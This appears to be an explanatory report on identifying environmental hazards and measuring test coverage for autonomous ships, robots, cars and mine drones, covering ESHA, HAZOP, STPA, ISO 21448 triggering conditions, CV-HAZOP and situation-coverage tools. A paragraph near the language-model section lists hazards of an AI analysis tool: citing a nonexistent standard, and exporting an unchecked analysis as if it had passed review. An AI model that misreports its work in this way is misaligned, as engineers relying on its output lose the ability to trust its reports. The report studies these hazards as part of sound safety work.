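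Points and lines are of little use at sea, so they sorted objects into those on the water, beneath it, above it and on shore. They added the seabed and the quality of data connections to the environmental features. They also turned the categories into questions for the ship's operator, such as how deep the water is, which vessels the ship meets and how often, and what radio equipment those vessels carry. The list therefore came from someone who knew the waters, whereas the rescue robot trial had no one with that kind of local knowledge.

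The operator's answers produced 43 entries. Engineers can also use data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, speed and course, to find out what a ship meets. AIS data omit many small pleasure boats, which need not carry a transponder, and any ship that has switched its transponder off. They also omit nearly everything that is not a ship. The operator's answers added kayaks, water scooters, military vessels, floating timber and drifting containers. This improves on AIS data, but the comparison is an easy one because AIS was not designed to record objects such as timber.

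Some of the entries were harmless in normal conditions. The power lines hang well above the ship, for example, but a natural disaster could lower them. A plastic bag could blow across a camera, and rubbish on the water could make a swimmer harder to recognise. Bolbot and colleagues think such things are worth recording for a new technology, although they note that discussing unlikely and minor cases took extra time.

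The main addition to ESHA is a ranking. Analysts score each item's likelihood from 1 (an encounter once a year or less) to 5 (tens of encounters a day) and its severity from 1 (one minor injury or about $8,000 of damage) to 5 (tens of deaths or about $80 million of damage), then add the two scores. Each step on either scale represents roughly a tenfold increase, so adding the scores is like multiplying the frequency by the harm, and an item that scores 9 is about ten times as important as one that scores 8.

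Small vessels scored highest. The ship meets about ten high-speed craft on a summer voyage and three on a winter one, so their likelihood score is 4. A collision could capsize such a boat and kill everyone aboard, so the severity score is 5, for a total of 9. Sailing boats, fishing vessels and fast passenger craft also scored 9. Fog, rain and hills that block the radar scored 7 or 8, people in the water scored 5, and military ships and submarines scored 4. Bolbot and colleagues concluded that the navigation system needs strict requirements for detecting small boats, and should alert the control centre when it detects a boat-sized object that it cannot classify.

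The likelihood score measures how often the ship meets something, not how often the ship hits it, so a high-ranked type of boat keeps its rank even if the ship always avoids it. A swimmer scores low because few people swim in cold Norwegian water, but the ship still has to recognise one. The ranking can help developers decide where to work first, but a low rank is a poor reason to ignore an item. The ranking also relies heavily on the operator's judgement, and Bolbot and colleagues recommend asking more operators and checking the answers against AIS and weather records. Later applications of ESHA under that name appear to be rare.

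### How other methods prompt analysts

Engineers more often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. Analysts combine each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "more" with "temperature" suggests overheating, and "reverse" with "flow" suggests liquid running backwards through a pipe. SHARD is a variant of HAZOP.

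*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots by applying guide words to diagrams of how people use them. One of the robots helps patients stand up, and one condition for this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition describes a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and falls. The task has nine conditions, so applying six guide words to each produces 54 deviations to consider. For a factory robot with a movable arm, the analyst considered 1,694 deviations and identified 21 hazards in less than half a month of work.

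HAZOP covers the tasks in the diagrams thoroughly, but Guiochet acknowledges that neither the diagrams nor the tables explicitly include environmental conditions. The same row therefore covers a patient standing up in good light and in near darkness. The Bristol team had a similar problem with SHARD. For the courier, combining "less" with "braking" would lead an analyst to consider a robot that stops too slowly, but the analyst would still have to think of snow as the cause.

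System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the commands that control a system. Analysts ask how it could be dangerous for the controller to omit each command, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. They then ask why the controller might do so. If the courier brakes too late, for example, its software may have misjudged the grip on the road. An analyst could trace that error to snow, but only by working backward from the braking command.

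STPA is especially useful where several people and machines share control. For example, *A system safety assurance framework* extends STPA to produce test scenarios for interactions between a prototype autonomous vehicle and its safety driver.

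## What in the environment can mislead a learned perception component?

An analyst using ESHA might list a guide dog under "animals" and record that the robot could classify it as a bag. The worksheet has no prompt for the cause, which could be a dark coat against a dark floor, low sun shining into the camera, or a smear of coffee on the lens. Any of these could mislead the robot even if all its parts were working.

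*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, reviews what can go wrong with each type of sensor. Glare, fog and raindrops on the lens degrade a camera's image. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark, but fog and snow scatter the pulses and very dark surfaces absorb them. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but its signals can bounce between reflective surfaces and produce a "ghost" object where there is nothing.

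A learned detector may make mistakes about things that were rare in its training data, even when the image is clear. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) considers a factory vehicle that misreads a reflective floor as open space and whose detector is biased against dark objects because its training data were not varied enough. Chambers, of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, adds guide words such as "misinterpretation" and "overconfidence" to HAZOP so that analysts consider such errors. The worksheet is only conceptual, so it doesn't show whether the new words help analysts find more hazards.

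### Hazards with no broken part

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers who apply it assume that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases where this assumption fails, which according to the standard are particularly relevant to machine learning. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These may be in the specification, which might omit an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range.

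A triggering condition is an environmental condition that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever leads to the mistake, perhaps the sign's position on a bend, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. The braking is hazardous, but it will hurt someone only in some circumstances, such as when another car is following too closely to stop.

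*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has a narrow field of view. The radar detects a slower car in good time on a straight road, but on a curve the car is outside its view until late. The slower car on the curve is the triggering condition, but the same road would cause no trouble with a wider radar. A list of triggering conditions therefore applies to one particular system, and can go out of date when someone fits a new sensor or retrains a detector. ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it causes such a problem.

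*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises these definitions as circular. The standard defines hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies in terms of hazardous behaviour, so none of them can explain what hazardous behaviour is. A developer can avoid this circularity by setting a measurable limit, such as the hardest braking it will accept when the road ahead is clear. ISO allows such acceptance criteria, but the developer has to justify the limit.

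### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe the goal as reducing the risk from both hazardous groups. For the courier robot's designers, who thought of ice but not of snow on the verge, the four groups might look like this:

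| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dry grass, where the robot can stop | Black ice that the robot detects too late |
| Unknown | A street parade that the robot would pass safely | Snow on the verge |

If a test reveals the problem with snow, the scenario becomes known. If the designers then change the robot so that it stays on the road in snow, the scenario may no longer be hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. For rare conditions, such testing has the same problem as test mileage.

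*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that a scenario can be unknown either because nobody has listed one of its factors or because nobody has considered a particular combination of listed factors. A developer who has listed both low sun and wet roads may still not have considered the glare when they occur together, and adding more factors to the list would not fix that.

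Dividing broad headings into finer ones is one way to extend the list. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database that divides environmental conditions into groups such as weather and illumination, then divides weather into rain, snow and fog, and grades each as light, medium or heavy. This makes heavy snow hard to overlook, but the ice-cream van still has no obvious place in the database. Wan's master's thesis from Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), concludes that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. ISO began studying a working draft for a new edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026.

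### A checklist for computer vision

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) is one of the most thorough attempts to list what can mislead a vision system. It applies HAZOP to the flow of information carried by light. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, reflects off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. The paper defines a hazard as anything on this path that causes a loss of information.

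They divided the path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described each location by its parameters, 52 in total. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

The analysts combined each of the 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words are standard in HAZOP, such as "no", "more" and "as well as". The other ten concern space and time, such as "close", "faster" and "spatial periodic" (a regular pattern). For each combination, the analysts wrote down what it could mean, what would follow, and how that could harm the system's performance.

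One entry combines the location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no", meaning that an object has no texture. The object therefore looks uniform in the image, and the hazard is that the algorithm can't find reliable correspondences. This is a serious problem for stereo vision, which estimates distance by finding the same point in images from two cameras. A smooth white wall has no distinct points to match, so its estimated distance may be wrong or missing. The courier could have the same difficulty with a verge under fresh snow.

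Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis over the course of a year. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings. The final list had 947 entries, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that it has since grown to more than 1,000.

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check three public datasets for comparing stereo algorithms. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision. They could not decide on another 106 from the images alone, which left 289. They looked in the datasets for at least one example of each.

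| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Of the three datasets, KITTI covered the most hazards, but it had examples of only about a quarter of the relevant ones. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or one object hiding another. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor, so an algorithm could score well on them without ever processing such images. However, the percentages give every hazard equal weight, regardless of how common it is or whether it causes a slight error or a complete failure.

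Zendel and colleagues tested whether the hazards mattered by running six stereo algorithms on the images and comparing the error rate in the marked areas with the rate over the whole image. The error rate was higher in the marked areas for every algorithm on every dataset, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the difference was not due to the size of the areas.

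This shows that experts with the checklist can recognise difficult parts of an image. But they might have marked many of these areas without it, and the study had no comparison group. The six algorithms were also designed by hand rather than trained, and a neural network may have trouble with different things. On KITTI the results were erratic, partly because reflections and very dark materials also interfere with the laser scanner that recorded the true distances. The reference data were poorest in the marked areas, where only 37% of the pixels had a true distance to compare with.

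*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), a later study, applied a tailored checklist to five datasets and nine algorithms. Images with hazards again tended to be more difficult, and the paper lists test cases that all the datasets lacked.

### Degraded cameras

CV-HAZOP examines one deviation at a time, but a real camera may be old, dirty and in poor light all at once. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to describe such combinations for car cameras. It starts from an existing list of "noise factors", things that degrade the image, and keeps those that change the brightness or position of its pixels. Some, such as an unstable power supply, might count as faults under ISO 26262, but the detector has to deal with the degraded image either way.

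Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, may be normal, low or high. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the factors into five groups and make a separate grid of cells for each group.

| Group | Examples | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | misalignment, lens shape | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics, vibration of the mounting | 36 |
| Usage | scratched lens, obstruction, misplaced camera | 108 |
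| Environment | low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| System interaction | windscreen distortion, electromagnetic interference | 24 |

They describe these as pruned grids, with impossible combinations removed. But multiplying the numbers of states shows that pruning reduced only the usage grid, from 144 cells to 108. Ruling out vehicle impacts that leave the camera in place would have this effect, since it removes one of the four combinations of impact and misplacement.

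The five grids have 72 + 36 + 108 + 12 + 24 = 252 cells in total. A single grid covering all the groups would have

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 cells.

Separate grids leave out interactions between groups of factors. Low light is in the environment grid and a scratched lens is in the usage grid, so testers could cover both grids completely without trying a scratched lens at night, when it might scatter the glare of oncoming headlights. If testers keep the other four groups normal while they work through each grid, they cover about three in every million of the combined cells. The framework's table links vibration of the mounting, a change over time, to misplacement of the camera, a usage factor, but these are in different grids, so no cell can include both.

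Many of the 80.6 million combinations are probably unimportant, but testers cannot tell from the separate grids which ones matter. Possenti and colleagues put faults with several interacting causes in a separate category, "synergistic", and say they know of no earlier systematic catalogue of them. They have also released software with 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. Testers could use it to try selected combinations, although Possenti and colleagues demonstrate it with example images and do not measure how often such combinations occur on the road.

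### Requirements for particular conditions

Shahbeigi and colleagues use the cells to write safety requirements. AMLAS, York's guidance for machine-learning safety cases, distinguishes performance requirements from robustness requirements, which specify where the performance must hold. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers should combine the two by attaching a bounded set of conditions to each performance requirement. In their example, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly under all the conditions in a given row of a grid. The first row of the usage grid has no degradation, the second has altered vehicle settings, and the third has a slightly scratched lens.

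A requirement in this form makes a failure easier to locate. If the detector meets the requirement for the first row but not the third, the developer knows to investigate scratches. But the example gives no numerical limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss, and a tester would need one.

Another problem is that the framework defines the states by their effect on the detector. A "low" scratch is one that the detector can tolerate, and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection, so by definition the detector passes with low scratches and fails with high ones before anyone has run a test. Measuring the scratch itself, for example by its length or the light it scatters, would avoid this. Shahbeigi and colleagues call their work a position paper, and its expert input is illustrative. They did not test a detector, and they leave which cells to test first to future work.

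*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) provides experimental evidence that developers need to check performance separately in each condition. Patel and Jung studied lidar car detectors, each of which combined several separately trained networks. A detector rejected a detection if the networks' estimates of the car's position differed too much or their confidence that the car existed was too low. Patel and Jung set the rejection threshold in one condition so that the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones stayed below a limit, then used the same threshold in another condition.

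When each lidar frame was treated as independent evidence, some thresholds that met the limit at close range failed at long range, and some that met it in clear weather failed in rain. The thresholds that still met the limit also rejected most of the correct detections, so the vehicle's planning software would not have received most of the real cars. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections did not fall in rain, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

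However, successive frames from one drive are very similar, so they are not really independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met, or that any threshold had failed after a change of condition. By the 3/n rule, showing that the share of wrong detections in rain is below 5% takes about 60 independent recordings in rain, even if the detector accepts no wrong detections. Meeting the same standard separately in each of the 252 camera cells would take about 15,000 recordings. Testers could need fewer if they added artificial scratches or darkness to the same 60 recordings, but the result would then depend on how realistic these effects were.

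### Language models as hazard analysts

These lists take people a long time to produce, so researchers have tried using language models. The largest comparison with human analysts is *SAFARI* (2026), by Wu, Wang and colleagues. It uses 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, which certified safety engineers had analysed in workshops. Every case involves the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary. Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 of these cases to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked them to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate the risk.

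Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed well with engineers' scores on a sample of 180. With three worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for describing how the event would arise in that situation was 0.2. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The low scores may partly reflect information missing from the scenarios. In one published example, the engineers' version mentions a downhill road, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope.

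The models were also poor at rating risk. The best score for the overall risk class was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. For comparison, two engineers who reviewed the original analyses agreed about 90% of the time, although checking an existing answer is easier than producing one.

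SAFARI is only indirect evidence about triggering conditions, because it starts with a broken part and gives the model the situation, whereas an analyst looking for triggering conditions has to think of the situation when nothing is broken. But the models tended to leave out details that such an analyst would need, such as visibility and grip.

Smaller studies have used models for more of the analysis. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini perform STPA and a similar method without human help. Both models quickly produced a lot of material, but their answers did not address the system as a whole or build on earlier ones. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a more structured approach on a factory task shared by people and machines. The researchers led the model through set steps and gave it relevant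 documents. This produced a better set of hazards than an ordinary prompt and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but the list was less complete than one by experts alone.

A simulator can check some of a model's suggestions. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), an AI system writes unusual scenarios as structured text, and a simulator runs them to identify which contain triggering conditions. The simulator represents the surroundings as positions on a grid instead of realistic images, so it is better suited to testing clutter and narrow passages than glare or a dirty lens. A more direct comparison with people would give analysts and a model the same camera system and count the triggering conditions each found that later tests confirmed. Published studies of this kind appear to be rare.

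Using a language model also introduces hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that its developers applied to itself. The resulting list of hazards included citing a safety standard that does not exist, giving different results on different runs without telling the user, and exporting an unchecked analysis as if it had passed review. A reviewer can check whether a standard exists, but a triggering condition the model left out is much harder to notice.

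## What is situation coverage and how is it measured?

Once a developer has divided the operating conditions into cells, it can calculate the situation coverage of its tests. In the simplest form of the measure, which Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015,

situation coverage = cells exercised ÷ cells defined.

If the courier robot's tests exercise 32 of the 128 cells that its developer has defined, their situation coverage is 25%.

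Testers can use situation coverage to judge existing tests and find conditions they missed. A program that generates tests can also use it to find which cells are still empty. Without a number to improve, such a program can only try situations at random or work through all of them. Alexander and colleagues discuss both uses, but think the measure may be most valuable for checking tests that came from elsewhere.

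A coverage criterion is practical only if testers can calculate the percentage covered and have a realistic chance of reaching 100%. They can't calculate the percentage of a robot's faults that their tests have triggered, because nobody knows how many faults it has. They could calculate the percentage of all possible road maps they have tried, but they would never get close to 100%. The 2015 report therefore uses an example simple enough to draw on one page.

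### Junctions and road users

The system under test is a self-driving car in a simulator, where roads can meet at any angle. To get a manageable list, Alexander and colleagues round each road's direction to north, south, east or west. Each direction then either has a road or does not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One of these has no roads, leaving 15 junction shapes.

| Roads that meet | Shape | Number |
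|---|---|---|
| One | dead end | 4 |
| Two | straight road | 2 |
| Two | bend | 4 |
| Three | T-junction | 4 |
| Four | crossroads | 1 |

Rounding the road directions loses some information. Two roads that leave a junction in nearly the same direction are counted as one, and a hairpin bend may disappear. Alexander and colleagues would want at least eight directions in real use, and perhaps 16. By the same arithmetic, eight directions give 255 shapes and 16 give 65,535.

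The second list has four kinds of road user: car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian. The car under test has to interact with each, meaning it must act to avoid breaking a traffic rule with respect to that road user, so a lorry passing in the distance doesn't count.

Testers can combine the lists in two ways. If the tests must include every junction shape and every kind of road user, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cells. Testers could fill all 19 even if the car only met a lorry on a straight road. If the tests must include every kind of road user at every junction shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 cells, including one for a lorry at a crossroads. The second method is more demanding, but its total grows faster. Adding three types of driver (expert, poor and drunk) would bring the first total to 22 cells and the second to 180.

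Even the longer list can miss a fault. Suppose traffic drives on the left, and the car is turning right from the east while a lorry is turning left from the north. Each is heading for the road the other is leaving. The car's software doesn't account for the length of other vehicles, so it times its turn to match the lorry's. But the lorry takes longer than a car to clear the junction and its rear swings out further, so the two may collide, or the car may have to swerve.

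Testers can fill all 60 cells without seeing this happen, because the cells do not record which way anyone is going. At a crossroads, two vehicles on different roads can arrive in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, and each can leave by any of three roads, which gives 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 pairs of paths. The car and the lorry turn as described in only four of these, one for each direction the car may come from. If testers fill the cell with a single run and choose the paths at random, they have a 1 in 27 chance of getting the right pair. The vehicles' speeds and timing, and the size of the junction, may also have to be right.

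Alexander and colleagues suggest that testers might fill each cell ten times with different runs. Ten random choices of path would still miss the dangerous pair of turns about 69% of the time, since (26/27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. A test in another cell, such as a lorry at a T-junction, might reveal the same fault, but the criterion does not guarantee this. Alexander and colleagues claim only that the criterion forces testers to run cases with some of the properties needed to expose the fault, whereas a set of tests with no lorries at junctions could not expose it.

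### What counts as exercising a cell

Testers also have to decide what counts as covering a cell. Alexander and colleagues distinguish macro coverage, which concerns the situation as a whole, from micro coverage, which concerns the small encounters the system has as it moves through it. Trees are covered at the macro level if they are on the map. Micro coverage might require the car to follow another vehicle at a fixed distance, overtake it, or meet it head-on in the wrong lane.

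Macro coverage is easy to arrange because testers choose what goes on the map. They can sometimes use macro coverage to predict micro coverage. For example, if a parked car blocks the lane the robot needs, the robot will very probably have to overtake it. Longer sequences, such as following one vehicle through several turns, are difficult to set up because they depend on the robot's decisions. For these, the report suggests an evolutionary search, in which a program generates many situations, keeps those closest to the desired encounter, varies them and tries again.

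Testers can also score coverage before a run or during it. Before a run, they can do little more than check that the map contains both a crossroads and a lorry. The cell for that combination then counts as filled even if the lorry is at the other end of town and the car never goes near the crossroads. During a run, they fill the cell only when the car enters the crossroads and has to respond to the lorry there.

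Scoring during the run gives stronger evidence because it records an encounter that took place, whereas the earlier score records only that one was possible. It also takes more work, because someone has to write a program that recognises each kind of encounter, and Alexander and colleagues expect that deciding when two road users have "interacted" could be difficult. In a simulator, the program can look up where everything is, but on a real road it would have to rely on sensors, which may miss the same objects that the robot misses.

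### Why one test might stand for many

Running one test in a cell, or even ten, is useful only if the results indicate what would happen in the rest of the cell. Testers who rely on those results assume that the system behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout the cell, which is called the uniformity hypothesis. The hypothesis is false for the lorry at the crossroads, where the car is safe on some pairs of paths and dangerous on others.

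Alexander and colleagues think a coverage criterion has little value without a theory of why its cells divide the world in the right places, and they offer three possible grounds for such a theory. The first is past experience of which objects and combinations have caused trouble for similar systems. This ground is stronger for driverless taxis than it was in 2015, because they have since driven hundreds of millions of miles. It is weak for a new kind of robot, and Alexander and colleagues warn that autonomous robots are so unlike human drivers and ordinary software that experience with either may not carry over.

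A theory could also start from an abstract model of a robot, such as the general architecture from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that the Bristol team used in its hazard work. Two situations would belong in the same cell if the differences between them had no important effect on the model. This could work for planning, where a car has to yield to a red van and a blue van in the same way. It is less convincing for a learned detector, which may recognise one van and miss the other because of its colour, a detail an abstract model would probably leave out.

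The last suggestion is to divide the environment step by step, from general categories to concrete ones, with a reason for each division. A reviewer could then check that the developer had been systematic. But the divisions would be based only on the environment, and the uniformity hypothesis is also about the system. For example, dividing rain into light, medium and heavy does not show that a particular camera works equally well throughout the medium band.

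Researchers can also test a coverage criterion experimentally, by deliberately putting faults into the software and counting how many the tests find. Alexander and colleagues expect such experiments to expose weak criteria, but not to prove that a criterion is good enough for a safety-critical system, where the acceptable failure rate is far too low to measure this way.

### A generator that favours neglected conditions

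Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply situation coverage in a test generator called SitCov, which runs in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. In every test, a self-driving car meets one other vehicle at a T-junction. The self-driving car has a single camera and a neural network that detects vehicles, and it brakes when a detected vehicle is near the centre of the image and fills enough of it.

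SitCov records the directions missing from the 60-cell example. Two vehicles on different arms of a T-junction have 24 possible pairs of paths, and SitCov uses 12 in which the vehicles come into conflict. It also varies eight conditions, each with six levels: road friction, wetness, rain, standing water, cloud, wind, fog density and fog distance.

To choose the next test, SitCov counts how often it has used each level of a factor. It converts the counts into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives level i, used cᵢ times, the value

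pᵢ = e^(cᵢ) / Σ e^(cⱼ).

The most used levels now have the highest values. SitCov then inverts the values and rescales them to add up to 1, so the least used levels are the most likely to be chosen. If it inverts them by taking reciprocals, the weight of each level is proportional to e^(−cᵢ). Suppose SitCov has used five of the six levels of rain once and the sixth never. The sixth has a weight of 1 and the others about 0.37 each, so the next test has a 35% chance of using the sixth and a 13% chance of using each of the others. An ordinary random generator would give each level a 17% chance.

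SitCov makes this choice separately for each factor, so its counts resemble the 19-cell list more than the 60-cell one. It tracks 12 encounters and 6 levels for each of 8 conditions, or 60 entries in all, and 100 runs are enough to use each entry several times. But the encounters and conditions have 12 × 6⁸ = 20,155,392 combinations, and 100 runs can cover at most 0.0005% of them. SitCov could use every level of fog and standing water without ever combining the worst of both with a particular turn.

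The program's counts also describe what it set up, because Tahir and Alexander define a situation as the configuration before the run starts. The program steers the second vehicle towards a meeting point with the first, so the planned encounter should happen, but the count goes up whether or not it does.

The main reported benefit of SitCov is a more even spread of tests. With no faults added to the software, the car failed in 30 of 100 runs under both SitCov and random generation. The random generator used some encounters much more than others, and in some of them every run failed, but a 100% failure rate means little if it comes from one or two runs. SitCov tested each encounter about eight times, which makes the failure rates easier to compare. Even so, if the car passed all eight runs of an encounter, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A more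 even spread also doesn't by itself show that SitCov finds more faults than random generation.

The car failed more often as the amount of standing water rose, which Tahir and Alexander attribute to noise in the camera image, but lower road friction made little difference. They examined each condition separately and left the interactions between them to later work. The failures include some collisions that the car could not have avoided, for example when the other vehicle suddenly turned into it.

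SitCov needs no access to the car's code, which car companies seldom share with outside testers. The University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020), a post describing the project plan, proposed giving higher scores to situations in which the car failed, so that the generator would look for similar ones. The 2021 version doesn't do this, and its developers list it as future work.

### A drone in a mine

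York researchers have since moved from cars to drones that survey underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning, little light, and sometimes a person in the way. In *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024) saw a lack of well-defined situation coverage criteria for autonomous systems, nine years after the original proposal. They planned to track the relations between the drone and the things around it during a simulation and count how many different patterns occurred, which would have measured micro coverage as the simulation ran.

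The first working version is simpler. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tested a simulated quadcopter in a digital model built from laser scans of a mock mine. The drone takes off from an open area, flies into the mine, turns a corner, passes close to a wall and returns. It has a depth camera, which records distance as well as an image, and a neural network that detects people. The drone is meant to slow down when the network detects someone.

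Their description of the mine's operating conditions includes dust, methane, airflow, moisture, machinery and crew, and would produce thousands of combinations. For the first grid they kept five questions with two answers each:

- Does the mission require the drone to turn a corner?
- Is there an obstacle on its path?
- Is at least one of its waypoints near a wall?
- Is the mine completely dark?
- Is a person present?

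These give 2⁵ = 32 cells. Proma (2025) explains in *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*, an article for the university, that the team chose situations that were easier to generate in the simulator. This is a sensible way to start a research project, but it means even 100% coverage of the grid would provide no evidence about dust, which can blind a camera.

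SCALOFT picks a row of the grid at random, marks it as covered, and flies the drone. During the flight, a monitor checks two safety requirements: the drone must not collide with anything, and it must slow down and avoid any person it detects within a set distance. The monitor logs each violation with its time and position. Proma and colleagues kept the requirements general because they consider that sufficient to guide this kind of testing.

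SCALOFT marks the cell before the flight, so an obstacle counts as covered even if the drone crashes on its way there. This could be corrected using the log, which shows where the drone crashed.

The drone completed its mission in normal lighting with no obstacles or people. In total darkness it followed the route for a short distance and turned the corner, then hit a bar. Proma and colleagues think the depth camera still picked up some of the surroundings, which would explain how the drone got that far. The crash is a useful finding because nobody had put a fault in the software. But the grid has only two levels of light, so the crash does not show how dim the mine can be before the drone is in danger.

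They then added three faults, which they derived from HAZOP guide words.

| Guide word | Added fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects people three seconds late | It failed to slow down for a person |
| Unintended | A false collision signal every 20 seconds | It hit a wall |
| More | A larger threshold for reaching a waypoint | It went off course and crashed before the next waypoint |

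The monitor caught all three violations, which shows that it works but is little evidence that the grid helps find faults. Proma and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 situations revealed each fault, and a fault as disruptive as a false alarm every 20 seconds might have shown up in almost any of them.

The SCALOFT paper gives no final coverage figure. It defines coverage as the number of situations tested divided by the number generated, but if SCALOFT tests every situation it generates, that ratio is always 100%. To measure coverage of the grid, the denominator has to be all 32 cells, which the log also records. If each flight tests a cell chosen at random, with every cell equally likely, 32 flights will cover about 64% of the grid on average because some cells repeat, and covering all of it will take about 130. A generator like SitCov's would need fewer flights, and testing each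 cell in turn would need 32.

### Counting how evenly the tests are spread

The coverage percentage treats a cell with one test in the same way as a cell with a thousand. Proma therefore plans to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a share qᵢ of the tests falls in cell i, and there are N cells, the divergence from a perfectly even spread is

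D = Σ qᵢ log₂(N qᵢ).

If 100 tests are spread evenly across four cells, D is 0. If 97 tests are in one cell and one is in each of the others, coverage is still 100%, but D is about 1.76, close to its maximum of 2. By August 2025, the team had neither implemented nor tested the measure.

An even spread of tests isn't always best, since a dark mine with an obstacle may deserve more flights than an empty, well-lit one. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) runs only the situations whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Alexander and colleagues considered a similar idea in 2015, searching for difficult situations instead of varied ones. They objected that testers do not always know what will be difficult for a robot, and that if they did, they would nearly know where all the bugs were. But they accepted that, in practice, expected difficulty should be one factor in choosing tests.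 Testers who leave out the low-risk cells have to say so when they report coverage, because 100% of the high-risk cells may be a small part of the grid.

### Easy tests and missing cells

Alexander and colleagues warn that easy tests could satisfy a coverage criterion by filling the grid one cell at a time without ever challenging the robot. The risk is greatest when a program generates tests solely to fill cells. It is also hard to say when a single test is thorough enough, because a situation, unlike a scripted scenario, has no natural end.

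They base this warning partly on research into code coverage. *Moving the Goalposts*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, describes how test generators tend to take the shortest route to each part of the program, leave most inputs at their default values, and stop before an error has reached the output. A generator for the 60-cell grid might similarly place a slow lorry at every junction in clear weather and end each run as soon as the car started to respond.

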